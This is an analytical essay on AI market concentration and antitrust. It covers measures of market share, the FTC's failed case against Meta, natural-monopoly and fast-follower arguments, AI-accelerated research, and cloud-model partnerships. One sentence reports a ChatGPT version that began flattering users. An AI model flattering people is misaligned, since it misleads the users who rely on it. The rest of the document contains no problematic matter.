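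For models, measured concentration depends on the unit used. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic, and finds that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to get. Revenue gives more weight to expensive models, while token counts give more weight to cheap ones and to those that produce long answers. A download counts once, however much the model is used afterwards.

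Datasaur, an AI vendor, puts Anthropic's share at 65.1 percent of spending but only 30 percent of volume. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but the gap is plausible for a company selling a premium product. On those figures, Anthropic's customers paid, on average, more than four times as much per unit as other companies' customers. Measuring share by revenue rather than volume therefore makes Anthropic look like a firm approaching monopoly instead of a large competitor.

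Tunguz grants that OpenRouter isn't the whole AI economy. Its users are developers who can change models quickly, whereas a hospital that has spent a year testing one model is less likely to switch for a small saving. So open-weight models can have a high share on OpenRouter while three closed-model firms take most of the money that businesses spend on models.

Free assistants have no sales to count, so researchers have to count visits or users instead. Web traffic misses people who reach an assistant through a phone app or inside a word processor. User counts can overstate use, because somebody who tries three assistants in a month is counted three times, even if they do nearly all their work with one.

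None of these measures captures a model that its maker never sells. Suppose a firm sells 40 of the 100 units of AI work on the market and uses another 60 units itself. It accounts for 40 percent of sales but 62.5 percent of all the work. If it stopped selling and used all its output for its own projects, its share of sales would fall to zero.

In a 1945 case against the aluminum company Alcoa, a court had to decide whether to count output that a company uses itself in its market share. Alcoa sold some of its ingots and turned the rest into its own products. Judge Learned Hand put its share at over 90 percent if he counted all its ingots and ignored recycled metal, but about 33 percent if he counted recycled metal and left out the ingots Alcoa used itself. He chose the first method, reasoning that every product Alcoa made from its own ingots reduced demand for ingots on the open market.

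The same reasoning would count a model that writes software for its owner, if the software replaces something customers would otherwise have bought. Alcoa's ingots could be weighed, but outsiders have no good way to measure work done inside an AI firm. Each firm's computing power would be a rough substitute, since it includes every data center regardless of who uses it. But it wouldn't show whether the computers were training a new model, serving customers or doing the firm's own research.

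### How the case against Meta failed

In December 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook (now Meta), alleging that it had a monopoly in "personal social networking" and had protected it by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The complaint also accused the company of denying competing app makers the software connections they needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*.

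The FTC's market contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a minor app called MeWe. The agency argued that people used these apps to keep up with friends and family, but went to TikTok and YouTube to watch videos. Leaving out those two very large services made Meta look dominant.

The court dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Meta in 2021 because it offered too few facts to suggest monopoly power. The claims about app makers failed because Meta had lifted its restrictions in 2018, and the statute the agency relied on covers only violations that are under way or about to happen.

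The FTC's amended complaint against Meta survived in 2022, though the court warned that the agency might face a "tall task" in proving its claims. In 2024 the court let most of the case go to trial but again saw "hard questions" ahead, according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn't "Like" FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. After a six-week trial without a jury, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025.

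Much of the evidence concerned where people went when they couldn't use an app. Boasberg relied on field experiments, outages and India's ban of TikTok, as well as ordinary usage data. According to Kellogg Hansen (2025), a law firm that represented Meta, he concluded that people moved in large numbers among Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

This evidence doesn't quite fit the hypothetical monopolist test. An outage shows where people go when an app disappears, but they might not leave at all if it became only slightly worse. Someone may watch YouTube while Facebook is down and still have no other way to see a cousin's wedding photos. India's ban has the further limitation that it shows where TikTok's users went, when the FTC needed to know where Meta's would go.

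But Boasberg had other grounds. He found that the four apps had "evolved to have nearly identical" features, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports. Meta's feeds had filled with short recommended videos in place of friends' posts. With TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta no longer had a monopoly.

The FTC's task was harder because, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's summary, it had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, regardless of the power Meta had when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. Boasberg accepted that the narrow market might have existed in 2012, 2014 or even 2020, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*. So the FTC may have been right about the market when it sued and still have deserved to lose under Boasberg's reading of the law.

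Critics of big technology companies can fairly complain that Meta got to keep whatever it gained in the years when it faced less competition. But Meta's defenders can reply that it rebuilt its apps because TikTok was taking its users' time, which is roughly how competition is supposed to work.

The FTC has appealed. In August 2026, Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Meta decides what goes into the feeds, and users might want more posts from friends but have nowhere better to get them. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still asking the court to revive the case in October.

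A case against a frontier firm could have the same problem sooner. The FTC's case took almost five years from complaint to judgment, and five years ago ChatGPT didn't exist. An agency that defined a market for chatbots today might have to defend that definition at a trial held after most people have switched to agents built into their phones.

### Looking beyond market shares

Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, point out that digital products change every few months, so a firm's market share today may be a poor predictor of its share next year. In response, Hovenkamp would require a higher share than usual before inferring market power, insist that the share last, and look for other evidence connecting it to power. This would protect firms that are only temporarily ahead, but it would also delay action, and neo-Brandeisians worry that competitors may be gone by then.

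Thomas goes further, arguing that where nobody can calculate reliable shares, the usual steps of defining a market, measuring shares and judging power merge into one. An agency then has to study directly how firms constrain each other. He recommends more research, especially surveys, which could ask companies what they would do if their AI supplier raised its prices. The answers would be useful, though people often overstate their willingness to switch.

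The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also tracks which developers offer the best quality available at a given price. That group grew from two to eight over three years, and most places at the top lasted only a few months. These findings are good evidence of rivalry among developers but weaker evidence about customers, since a developer can offer an excellent bargain and still sell very little.

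The OECD's broader paper, *Competition in the age of AI* (July 2026), examines how AI relates to market power across the economy. Companies that adopted older, non-generative AI showed no significant increase in market power. For generative AI, the paper found signs of opportunity for small firms, alongside advantages for firms that were already capable. These results depend on firms' exposure to the technology, which is different from how much they use it.

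The findings about companies that develop AI are less reassuring. Sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated, and AI patents were associated with faster growth in markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. The link was strongest in information and communications technology. Start-ups attracted plenty of investment, but large incumbents often bought them.

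These are correlations, and a company might have both more patents and higher markups because its products are better. Patents may also be a poor guide to frontier firms, which can protect a model by keeping it secret. The paper gives officials a reason to watch AI developers more closely than AI users, but it can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has monopoly power.

*Practical competition policy tools for digital platforms* (2020) acknowledged that courts have no standard technique for judging competition through innovation that is comparable to the 5 percent test for prices. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026), who works at Japan's competition authority, instead proposes a dashboard of six indices: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. Market mobility presumably covers how often the leaders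 change places.

The dashboard would separate facts that a single market share combines. On the OECD's numbers, model makers would score well on entry and innovation, but the small number of chip suppliers would lower the score for access to inputs. An official could then see that the model market is lively and that its weak point is the supply of chips.

Combining the indices is harder, because Aoki lets their weights vary between technologies and over time. Suppose an agency scores a market's competitiveness at 2 out of 10 for inputs and 7 for everything else. With equal weights the average is about 6.2, but if inputs count for half it falls to 4.5. Both weightings are defensible, and a company's lawyers would attack whichever one hurt their client's case. The dashboard is therefore better suited to deciding which markets to investigate than to proving a case in court.

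Measuring concentration would also require current data. In *Competition in Generative AI*, the think tank cep calls for the European Commission's competition department to carry out partly automated market assessments every month. Officials could then at least avoid using 2023 market shares to assess the chip market in 2026.

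## Testing whether a lead would last

Market share shows only who is ahead now. An official deciding whether to act against a leading model maker also needs to know whether rivals can catch up, because six months of high prices do much less damage than twenty years of them. The best-known reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI may be a natural monopoly.

### The argument from costs

The condition for a natural monopoly, written as a formula, is:

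C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Here C is the cost of producing a quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the quantities that two firms would make if they split the market. Economists call costs that satisfy this condition subadditive. Costs are often subadditive when starting production is expensive and each further unit is cheap, but not always. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, imagine a factory that could make every ping-pong ball the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, but if demand outgrew the first, a new company might build the next one more cheaply than the old company could.

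Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, argued that machine learning has subadditive costs. Training a system takes a lot of computing and answering a query takes little, so the average cost per query falls as use grows. Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent. A firm that answers a billion queries spends 11 cents on each, while a firm that answers ten billion spends 2 cents. The larger firm can profit at a price the smaller one can't match without losing money.

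Narechania also argued that the first product on the market could gain an advantage from data, because it collects data from real customers before any competitor does. Its maker can use that data to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users, who supply more data. The leader could therefore end up with a better product as well as a cheaper one.

Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) adds economies of scope, which exist when one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A single model can edit prose, check code and plan a holiday, so its maker can spread the cost of training over all those customers. A firm that trained its own model only for travelers would have to recover the whole cost from them. It could instead adapt an open-weight model, as long as other developers keep releasing good ones.

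Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. If the market stayed the same size, fewer and fewer firms could afford to compete. But the market was growing too, and they thought it unclear whether the market or the spending would grow faster.

Their revisions show how hard it is to forecast whether a lead will last. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of other models and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users pick the better of two answers. The top model's score implied that users would prefer it to the fourth-ranked model only about 58 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

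The original GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, and OpenAI had updated its model seven times, so most of those labs had passed OpenAI's old model but not its current one. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals. Rivals evidently found it easier to match an OpenAI model than to win OpenAI's customers, although OpenAI later lost its lead among businesses to Anthropic.

### The fast-follower reply

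Goldstein and Salib accept that training is expensive and answering questions is cheap. They deny that this keeps rivals out, partly because capability follows a power law, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computing. Suppose a model's prediction error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C now stands for the computing used in training. Halving the error takes about a million times as much computing, but a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing has an error just 12 percent higher.

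Training also gets cheaper. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given capability halves every eight months, so a $1 billion training run would cost $125 million two years later. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the 19th century, they argue, a second railroad could soon have competed with the first on price.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research that made the low cost possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now train a similar model for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the research.

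That is a good answer about V3, but falling costs also help the leader, which can spend the savings on a better model. A follower can therefore sell last year's capability cheaply, and the leader's power over price depends on how many customers need this year's. Hardly anyone needs the newest model to summarize a meeting, but small differences in accuracy compound over long jobs. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a hundred-step job without a mistake 37 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time.

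Goldstein and Salib also think user data has lost much of its value. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that worked. This takes well-designed problems and virtual practice environments, and chat logs add little. Too much user feedback can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one version of ChatGPT began flattering people. Korinek and Vipra likewise consider user data a minor source of quality. They cite the economist Joshua Gans's result that learning from data can favor the trailing firm if each extra batch helps less than the last.

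This is fairly convincing about chatbots but may be less true of agents, because a company whose agents do real jobs can see where those jobs go wrong. Goldstein and Salib allow for this with the example of a model that learns an electrician's work by directing a person on site. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing, since the model must attempt each problem many times, so the change helps a firm with few users only if it has many computers.

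Finally, they note that the products differ. Some people find Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's, and a customer might pay for one to write code and the other to do math. This makes it less likely that one firm will take the whole market. But it gives each firm some power over the customers who like its product best, because they won't leave over a small price increase.

### What a second firm adds to the bill

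Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's costs at roughly $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it, and its revenue at more than $10 billion. One firm could supply the market for $6 billion. Two firms, each with its own model and half the customers, would spend $7 billion, or about 17 percent more. So the strict condition for a natural monopoly still holds on these figures, although the title of their essay suggests otherwise.

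They argue more convincingly that the waste is small compared with demand. The duplicated $1 billion is less than a tenth of what customers pay, so buyers would be better off if competition lowered prices by slightly more than 10 percent. Narechania had partly conceded this in 2022, writing that software's fixed costs are modest compared with those of a power plant and electric grid, so competition in software wastes less.

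The same figures give a rough idea of how many firms the market could support. If revenue is $10 billion, $5 billion is left after running costs, enough for five firms to spend $1 billion each on training. If competition cut revenue to $8 billion and running costs stayed the same, $3 billion would be left, enough for three firms.

### How close the followers are in late 2026

If the reply is right, followers should stay close. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months.

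Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week as Kimi, scored 159.4. The uncertainty ranges for the Kimi and OpenAI scores overlap, so a single point should not be given much weight.

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap don't quite match. Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The difference may arise because the leading score rises in jumps, so a follower can be close to the previous leader but well behind the newest one.

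Most other tests put the lag at more than four months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute on cyber skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results on cyber skills and furniture assembly, which tests visual reasoning. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

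| Test | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills (AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | Undated | 4 to 6 months |
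| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | Undated | 8 to 10 months |

The later figures are larger, but they come from different tests, so they don't prove that the lag is growing. The gap between results on public and private benchmarks is a bigger problem for the fast-follower argument. Some followers may be training their models to score well on popular tests. If so, customers with unusual work would find those models further behind than the headline figure suggests.

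*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and a company is unlikely to publish the tests that make it look worst, so these counts are probably flattering. Still, a model that was far behind would struggle to beat a leading one on 12 of 35 tests.

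Followers have also needed much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 with about one-eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, and that the model scored within 2 points of GPT-5. Epoch AI calls its computing figure for GPT-5 speculative, but even if that figure is several times too high, the result supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that a near-frontier model costs far less than a frontier one.

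But open-weight competition depends on companies choosing to give their models away. Goldstein and Salib count Meta among these companies, but in April 2026 Meta released a strong model, Muse Spark, that Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's own service. Korinek and Vipra had argued that Meta gave its earlier models away because it made its money from advertising and because, having started late, it had little hope of selling a weaker model. A follower that catches up has more reason to charge. If it stops releasing its models openly, it still competes with the leaders, but its customers can no longer run the model themselves.

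Followers may also depend on access to the leaders' models. One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. If a frontier firm kept its best model for its own use, followers could still copy published research and hire the firm's engineers, but they could not distill that model.

### Costs beyond the training run

The $1 billion in Goldstein and Salib's example pays for one training run. A firm that stopped there would soon fall behind. To stay near the frontier, it must also pay for research, failed experiments and the next run, and Korinek and Vipra note that published estimates usually cover only the final run. Goldstein and Salib attribute the frontier firms' losses mostly to research and growth, and they doubt that past investments have failed to pay off. They may be right, but if a firm would lose its customers by ending its research, the research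 is a fixed cost of staying in the market. If that research cost $3 billion a year, the market in the example above could support only one firm.

Spending on data centers is larger still. West (2026) told the Senate banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on them in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier. The four expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. That sum overstates the cost of entry, because much of it pays for serving customers, a cost that grows with demand, and because these companies also rent computers to other firms, including their rivals. The true cost of entry is somewhere between the $1 billion and the $700 billion, but outsiders can't easily tell where.

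The market can support more firms only if it grows faster than each firm's fixed costs. Anthropic's fivefold rise in revenue in five months suggests the market has been growing very fast. If the money left after running costs triples in a year and fixed costs also triple, the market can support as many firms as before. If that money only doubles while fixed costs triple, a market with room for five firms will have room for three.

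Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. This shortage of computers makes a monopoly less likely, because a leader without spare computers can't take over its rivals' customers. But it also helps protect the few firms that already have capacity, because a newcomer can't easily rent computers.

The same problem affects the Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares only two sites, so it doesn't measure the overall gap between the two countries.

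If followers simply waited for training costs to halve every eight months until they could afford the leader's last run, a fourteenfold disadvantage would put them about two and a half years behind, but the measured lags are mostly well under a year. Chinese labs may be unusually efficient, or may be learning a great deal from American models. The leaders also may not have put their largest data centers fully to use yet, in which case the lag could grow as they do. The short lag in 2026 is therefore good evidence that having less computing hasn't kept followers out so far, but weaker evidence that it won't in 2028.

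### AI that speeds up AI research

Theories of platform monopoly were written for companies whose products could not do research. A better search engine attracted more users, but it didn't help much with designing the next one. AI models can write the code and run the experiments that lead to better models. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, in which the lab with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next model, and that model speeds up its research again. They expect the leader to pull away unless further progress gets difficult too quickly. Their evidence in 2024 was thin, and included Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code.

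Anthropic has since published a broader measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a piece of work is hard to define. But rating errors alone would not easily explain such a large rise in six months.

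The share of work that AI leads is different from the speed of research. If the 26 percent were a share of the time a project takes, and Claude reduced that part to nothing, the project would take 74 percent as long as before, so research would be about 35 percent faster. At 90 percent, research would be ten times as fast. The effect could therefore be modest now and very large later, unless the remaining human work turns out to be the hardest part to speed up.

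The evaluation group METR found signs of faster progress at OpenAI in the company's published record of its models' pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

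AI-assisted research could explain this, but so could better data, more computing or a single good idea that a rival will soon copy. Predicting OpenAI's code is a narrow task, and a model may improve at it without improving as much at law or chemistry. Epoch AI's general index showed no comparable acceleration through April 2026, when the leading score was still close to its earlier trend of 14 points a year. Even a real acceleration at OpenAI would threaten competition only if its rivals weren't also speeding up.

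The top scores on Epoch AI's index show little sign that one firm was pulling away from the others by April 2026. The lead passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. Several of these leads were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In April, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of one another, a gap equivalent to less than four months of progress.

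To tell whether a lead is compounding, an official should look at the lag in months as well as the gap in points. If a leader and a follower both double their pace from 14 to 28 points a year and the follower stays seven months behind, the gap grows from about 8 points to about 16. A lag that grew from seven months to ten and then to fifteen, especially on private benchmarks, would be better evidence of the feedback loop. So would one firm keeping the top score through several generations while its rivals had similar amounts of computing power.

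Evidence that followers were keeping pace would include a steady lag while the frontier sped up, frequent changes of leader, and new firms reaching the top few places. But if the leader can charge far more than a follower and still have its customers a year later, the follower's model isn't a good enough substitute, regardless of its benchmark scores.

Even a steady lag would be only partly reassuring, because the leader's advantage could become worth more without lasting any longer. When models improve slowly, a customer who uses a seven-month-old one loses little. If AI research became several times faster, seven months might separate a model that helps a chemist from one that can run the laboratory.

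Selling the best models weakens the feedback loop, because rivals can use them in their own research. Any lab can use Claude to write code if Anthropic is willing to sell it access. The risk is greatest when a firm keeps its strongest model to itself. It is also hardest to see then, because outside benchmarks mostly cover released models. AI systems that do research run on computers, so a firm with fourteen times as many computers could run far more of these systems. The gap between American and Chinese data centers could therefore matter more than it has so far.

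### What a bust could do to the followers

The argument so far assumes that investors keep paying. In many digital platform markets, Korinek and Vipra write, a first mover attracted many competitors, and all of them lost money for years. When investors stopped paying, most gave up and left one or a few firms to collect the profits. In AI, they think rising costs were already part of the reason that Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of the smaller firms Inflection, Adept and Character.AI in 2024.

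The bust that Wheeler warned of in November 2026 could produce the same result across the AI industry unless regulators act first. Unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, many of their competitors need new money from investors. A follower with a cheap, excellent model could still fail because it ran out of cash a year too early.

Signs of strain appeared that autumn. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. Parekh also puts peak AI investment at 3.6 percent of US GDP, compared with 2.2 percent for the railroads. West cites a projection by Morgan Stanley analysts that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. A bust is not certain, and Parekh expects the data centers to be built, but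 more slowly.

A bust could also help newcomers, because bankrupt companies sell their equipment cheaply. When a railroad failed, the next owner could still use its track. AI chips go out of date much faster, so a start-up that waited several years to buy them cheaply might get computers nobody wants. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are absent this time. It suggests that open-weight research might be the asset that survives. People who had downloaded a model could keep using it after its maker closed, but nobody would fund the next version, so the model would fall further behind the leading ones.

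Regulators would have to judge these sales under pressure. If a struggling model maker can't raise money, blocking its sale to Google might preserve a competitor long enough for another buyer to appear, or the company might close anyway and Google could hire its engineers.

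## Finding the conduct that could exclude rivals

Regulators can try to block a sale like that, but they have less to act on when a company simply has a long lead, because antitrust usually requires conduct as well as a dominant position. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, looks for acts that could create or prolong monopoly power by impairing rivals' opportunities. Such an act is exclusionary if it doesn't benefit buyers, if the firm could have delivered the same benefit without it, or if the benefit is too small to justify the harm.

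### How to examine a deal

For any investment, contract or takeover, an official needs to find out who gains control over whom, which rivals lose access to something they need, whether they can get it elsewhere, and what the companies claim the deal lets them do better.

A cloud company might invest in a model maker that promises in return to rent all its computers from that cloud for ten years. A 20 percent stake with no seat on the board probably gives the cloud little control. But rival clouds lose a customer, and other model makers lose a supplier if the cloud reserves its chips for its partner. Rival clouds will lose little business if the model maker accounts for 5 percent of all the computing that AI developers rent, but if it accounts for half, they may never grow large enough to compete. The companies will probably say that nobody would build an expensive data center without a guaranteed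 customer. That is plausible, but a three-year promise might have worked as well.

Refusals to supply are harder to judge. Slawson imagines that Microsoft dominates cloud computing and cuts off every model maker except OpenAI, although it has computers to spare. Microsoft would be giving up profitable sales, which makes sense only if it expects to gain from its customers' failure. If it took the computers back for its own model, and the model improved a lot, it would just be competing. The case is difficult if Microsoft takes the computers back and its model barely improves. An official would then have to work out what Microsoft had expected, which takes some expertise in machine learning and access to the company's internal results.

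A chip shortage makes such a cutoff more harmful, because the rival can't easily rent computers elsewhere. It also makes the cutoff easier to defend, because the cloud provider always has another use for the machines.

### Inside the cloud partnerships

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). To protect trade secrets, the staff often did not name the company a document came from.

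| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Part of a cloud company's investment in its partner comes back as payment for computing. If the company invests $4 billion and the partner spends $3 billion of it on computing that costs $2 billion to provide, the company's net cost for a $4 billion stake is $3 billion. An investor without data centers would have to pay the full $4 billion. One cloud company also noted that it could resell the computers or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

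These investments bought less formal control than their size suggests. Amazon and Google reportedly held nonvoting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits and, until July 2024, an observer on its board. But under its contract, at least one developer effectively couldn't release a new model through its own service before its partner's cloud had it, or offer a substantially better version to customers who bought directly. Such a term protects the cloud's customers from getting an older or worse model, but it also stops the developer from winning those customers away from the cloud with a better product.

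The cloud providers also learned a great deal about companies they compete with, since all three build their own models. Any large investor expects to see a company's accounts, but most investors don't sell a rival product. One provider received weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner. One planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

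The staff found some evidence that other developers were short of computing power. In 2023, one cloud provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed computers for brief periods. But the partnerships may not have caused the shortage, because demand for chips exceeded supply everywhere.

The staff didn't say whether any of this was illegal. Khan, then the agency's chair, went further in the FTC's announcement, saying such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of important inputs. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported publishing the study but advised readers to skip its section on possible effects or treat it with great skepticism. His skepticism was reasonable, because the staff had questioned only the five partners, and any harm would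 have fallen on other companies. But he also wanted the agency to make sure that the big technology companies didn't control AI developers in order to blunt competition from them, and to check that, the agency would have to question those other companies too.

### What the British authority decided

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same partnerships as possible mergers. It closed the Amazon case in September 2024 because Anthropic's British sales were below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any British market was too small. Two months later, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic (enough sway over its policy to count as a merger). In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review.

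None of these decisions resolved whether the partnership helped or harmed competition. The CMA did decide that question for Inflection, the model maker most of whose staff Microsoft hired in 2024. It ruled that hiring a team and licensing its technology could count as a merger, so a company can face a merger review in Britain even if it doesn't buy a start-up's shares. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

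### Do the partnerships spread power or competition?

In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi think the partnerships help the largest technology companies extend their power from one layer of the AI stack to the next. Chips are scarce, so model makers turn to the big cloud companies, which have the most. The cloud companies supply computers in exchange for a stake in the model makers and access to their models, then build those models into widely used products such as Microsoft Office. App makers come to depend on the same few models and find it harder each year to leave them.

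Stucke and Ezrachi argue that a company can keep its platform open to draw others in and then close it, like a Venus flytrap. They say Google did this with Android, keeping it open until most phones ran it. The comparison with AI is doubtful for now, because app makers can still switch models fairly easily. Their account of Microsoft is more convincing. They quote its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that Microsoft had the rights, people, computers and data to carry on alone if OpenAI disappeared. OpenAI would have found it much harder to carry on without Microsoft.

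Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees the deal between Microsoft and OpenAI as a sensible division of labor. Training a frontier model costs billions and may earn nothing, which is more risk than most venture capital firms will take. Microsoft had money and data centers, OpenAI had researchers, and together they overtook Google, which had invented some of the underlying technology. Barnett argues that anyone who calls the deal anticompetitive must show how OpenAI could have entered the market about as quickly without it.

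Barnett accepts that foreclosure can happen when a deal shuts out a rival at least as efficient as the excluding firm. But a supplier can't keep a model maker to itself if the model maker is free to leave, and OpenAI has become much freer. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, then kept a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, and gave that up in October. OpenAI has signed contracts with Oracle, Google and the smaller cloud provider CoreWeave. It has also sold its models to businesses for less than Microsoft charges for competing products built on them.

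The October 2025 agreement still tied OpenAI to Microsoft, however. OpenAI could buy computing from any provider, but it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft's cloud remained the only one where outside developers could get OpenAI's models through its programming interface. OpenAI's partnership with Amazon in 2026 suggests that it wanted more freedom in selling that service too.

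In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The deal gave Anthropic a third large cloud supplier, which supports Barnett's argument. It also gave Microsoft a stake in both of the leading independent model makers.

Regulatory scrutiny may have contributed to the looser terms. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI while several agencies were examining the partnership, and it might have kept its exclusive rights longer without their questions. The terms may also have loosened because OpenAI needed more computers than one company could build.

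Barnett counts investments by large technology firms in 648 AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025, most of them makers of tools and apps. Barnett suggests Microsoft was spreading its bets because it didn't know which layer would be profitable. The counts are rough (Barnett gives both 25 and about 96 as the number of companies Microsoft backed). A small stake in a legal app also counts the same as $13 billion in OpenAI, so the counts don't show that Microsoft's bets were not very spread out by value.

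Barnett is probably right that the partnerships increased the number of frontier firms in the market, and that by late 2025 they weren't depriving rivals of computing power. But his argument is mainly about exclusivity, and a cloud provider can see its competitor's weekly sales even under a non-exclusive contract. Regulators could accept the investments and still object to this flow of information.

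Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned in *The AI Octopus* (Project Syndicate, January 2024) that collusion and coordination among a handful of companies made extreme concentration "all but inevitable".

Part ownership can weaken competition even if nobody colludes. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 agreement. With that stake, if Microsoft wins a customer from ChatGPT who is worth $100 in profit, it gains $100 but its share of OpenAI's profits falls by $27. It still has a reason to compete, but a weaker one. Google is in a similar position when Gemini takes customers from Claude, because Google owns part of Anthropic.

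Prices have been falling fast and so far show little sign of coordination. The linked companies have also kept trying to take each other's customers. Posner's word "inevitable" therefore looks too strong, though coordination would be easier if there were fewer frontier firms and growth slowed.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

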